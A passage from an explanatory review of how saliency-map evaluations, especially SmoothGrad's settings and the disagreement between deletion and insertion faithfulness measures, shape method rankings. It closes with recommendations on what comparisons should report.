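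LATEC is good evidence that rankings depend on the measure, but its ranks may exaggerate small differences. Ranks don't show whether two methods are nearly tied, and Klein and colleagues adjusted a measure's settings when its scores barely separated the methods. Because they did this before comparing rankings, they couldn't favour a particular method.

### SmoothGrad's own settings

SmoothGrad's ranking also depends on how many noisy copies it averages and how much noise it adds. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, in *SAM*, compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800 on 1,735 ImageNet images, keeping the noise level at 0.15. They tested two ordinary networks and two adversarially trained ones. The maps hardly changed for the adversarially trained networks but were consistently less stable for the ordinary ones, even where they looked alike. The maps were also highly sensitive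 to the noise level.

Sampling error could explain much of the effect of the number of copies. Suppose the exact SmoothGrad scores have a variance of 1 across pixels, and the gradient at a single noisy copy has a random error with a variance of 50. Averaging 50 copies reduces the error variance to 1, so the map's correlation with the exact map is 1/√2, or 0.71. The correlation is 0.48 with 15 copies and 0.97 with 800. Two maps of the same image from separate sets of 50 copies would have a correlation of 0.5. Adversarial training makes gradients fluctuate less, so the error is smaller and 50 copies are enough.

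Hooker and colleagues averaged SmoothGrad's gradients over 15 noisy copies of each image, Stassin and colleagues over 50, and Yeh and colleagues over 200. If gradients vary widely between copies, averaging only 15 leaves much more noise in the maps. This might partly explain SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR, the test Hooker and colleagues used, although nobody has repeated that test with more copies.

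Bansal and colleagues also found that averaging more copies made the map of an ordinary ResNet-50 more like the plain gradient map of an adversarially trained one. In one example, structural similarity rose from 0.52 with no smoothing to 0.67 with 50 copies and 0.74 with 800. They warn that smoothing could hide the difference between two networks. However, the result doesn't rule out other explanations. Reducing random grain makes many pairs of maps more similar, and the two networks may respond alike to larger changes in the image even if their gradients differ.

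Bansal and colleagues found that changing the number of copies altered the deletion and insertion scores of individual images. Across the methods they studied, however, averages over the whole dataset largely hid such changes. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that the settings don't matter for a particular image. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether different settings would change SmoothGrad's rank among other methods.

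### Comparisons that mislead

Comparing every method at its default settings may be unfair, because a default may suit one network and not another. The same noise setting can also have a different effect depending on how the images are scaled. Stassin and colleagues used noise with a variance of 1. If they added it after normalising the images, as the software usually requires, it amounts to about 22% of the pixel range on ImageNet, slightly more than Smilkov and colleagues recommend. On images scaled from 0 to 1, the same setting would amount to 100% of the pixel range and would obscure the picture.

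Tuning each method is a problem because the best setting depends on the measure. In Yeh and colleagues' tests, for example, the noise level with the lowest infidelity did not give the most stable maps. Tuning only some of the methods would favour them.

The treatment of negative pixel scores can matter as much as the choice of method. In Brocki and colleagues' tests on medical scans, taking absolute values nearly doubled SmoothGrad's faithfulness score. Klein and colleagues instead discarded negative scores, as did Vandersmissen and Oramas, because some methods produce only positive ones. If half of a SmoothGrad map's scores are negative, discarding them leaves half the pixels tied at zero, and a removal test then deletes those pixels in an arbitrary order. Each of these treatments can be appropriate for some purposes, but if a ranking uses a signed map for one method and an absolute map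 for another, differences in treatment affect the result as well as differences between the methods.

### Faulty measures or different questions

The measures disagree either because they are bad at measuring faithfulness or because they measure different properties that are all called faithfulness.

The best evidence that some measures are faulty is that the controls score well. Random scores contain no information about the image or the network, so a measure that ranks them above real methods is probably measuring something other than faithfulness. In a deletion test, scattered black dots may disrupt the network more than a solid patch does, wherever the dots fall. The gain from blurring SmoothGrad's maps also suggests a fault, since it can come from the shape of the removed region. The edge filter's success is more ambiguous, because a network may really depend on edges, and a map made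 without using the network can still predict the effect of removing pixels.

The evidence that different measures test different things is strongest for insertion and deletion. Suppose a network recognises a dog if the image shows the whole face or the whole tail, each of which is two pixels. The class score is 1 if the network recognises the dog and 0 otherwise. One map ranks both face pixels above both tail pixels. Another ranks a face pixel first, then a tail pixel, then the other face pixel, then the other tail pixel.

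| Pixels deleted or inserted | Deletion, face first | Deletion, alternating | Insertion, face first | Insertion, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The alternating map scores better on deletion because it damages both parts early, while the face-first map scores better on insertion because it completes one part early. Both results describe the network correctly, but deletion measures how well a map finds what the network can't do without, whereas insertion measures how well it finds what is enough by itself.

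This could explain why Vandersmissen and Oramas found that coarse maps, which keep parts together, did better on insertion, while scattered gradient maps did better on deletion. They similarly conclude that the two measures reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view of the methods themselves, and cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

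However, not all disagreements between measures can be explained by their testing different things. Black and white baselines arguably test the effects of different changes to the image, but few people who want to know why a network labelled an image "dog" care about either change. A ranking that depends on which colour the tester picked is a poor guide to what they do want to know. A better measure might reduce this kind of disagreement, but it couldn't reconcile insertion with deletion.

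### What a comparison should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use saliency maps. Researchers would use it to report five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of perturbations, and the quantity a method passes back through the layers. Integrated Gradients depends mainly on the reference and the path. For SmoothGrad, the distribution of perturbations matters most, though multiplying its map by the input also adds a reference value of zero.

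A reader who wants to reproduce a SmoothGrad result needs more detail than this:

- the formula (SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad)
- the noise level as a share of the pixel range, and any clipping
- the number of noisy copies, and how much the map changes with a new set of them
- whether the map explains the class score or the probability
- the treatment of signs and colour channels, and any multiplication by the input or blurring

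Stassin and colleagues recommend repeating faithfulness tests with several baseline values. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several measures, comparing any new measure with older ones, and checking how a map could score well without being faithful. Random scores and an edge filter are simple controls for this last check, and scoring a blurred copy of each map would show how much of the map's score comes from blur.

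Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, follow part of this advice in testing their own explanation method. They say that no single measure is neutral between families of methods, so they report several and state the bias of each where it is relevant. For coarse maps, they delete regions instead of single pixels. This suits the maps, but choosing a test to fit their own method may also give it an advantage, so reporting results for both kinds of deletion would be more convincing.

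Average scores should come with the share of images on which each method beats the others. Readers could then distinguish a method that is slightly better on nearly every image from one that is much better on a few.
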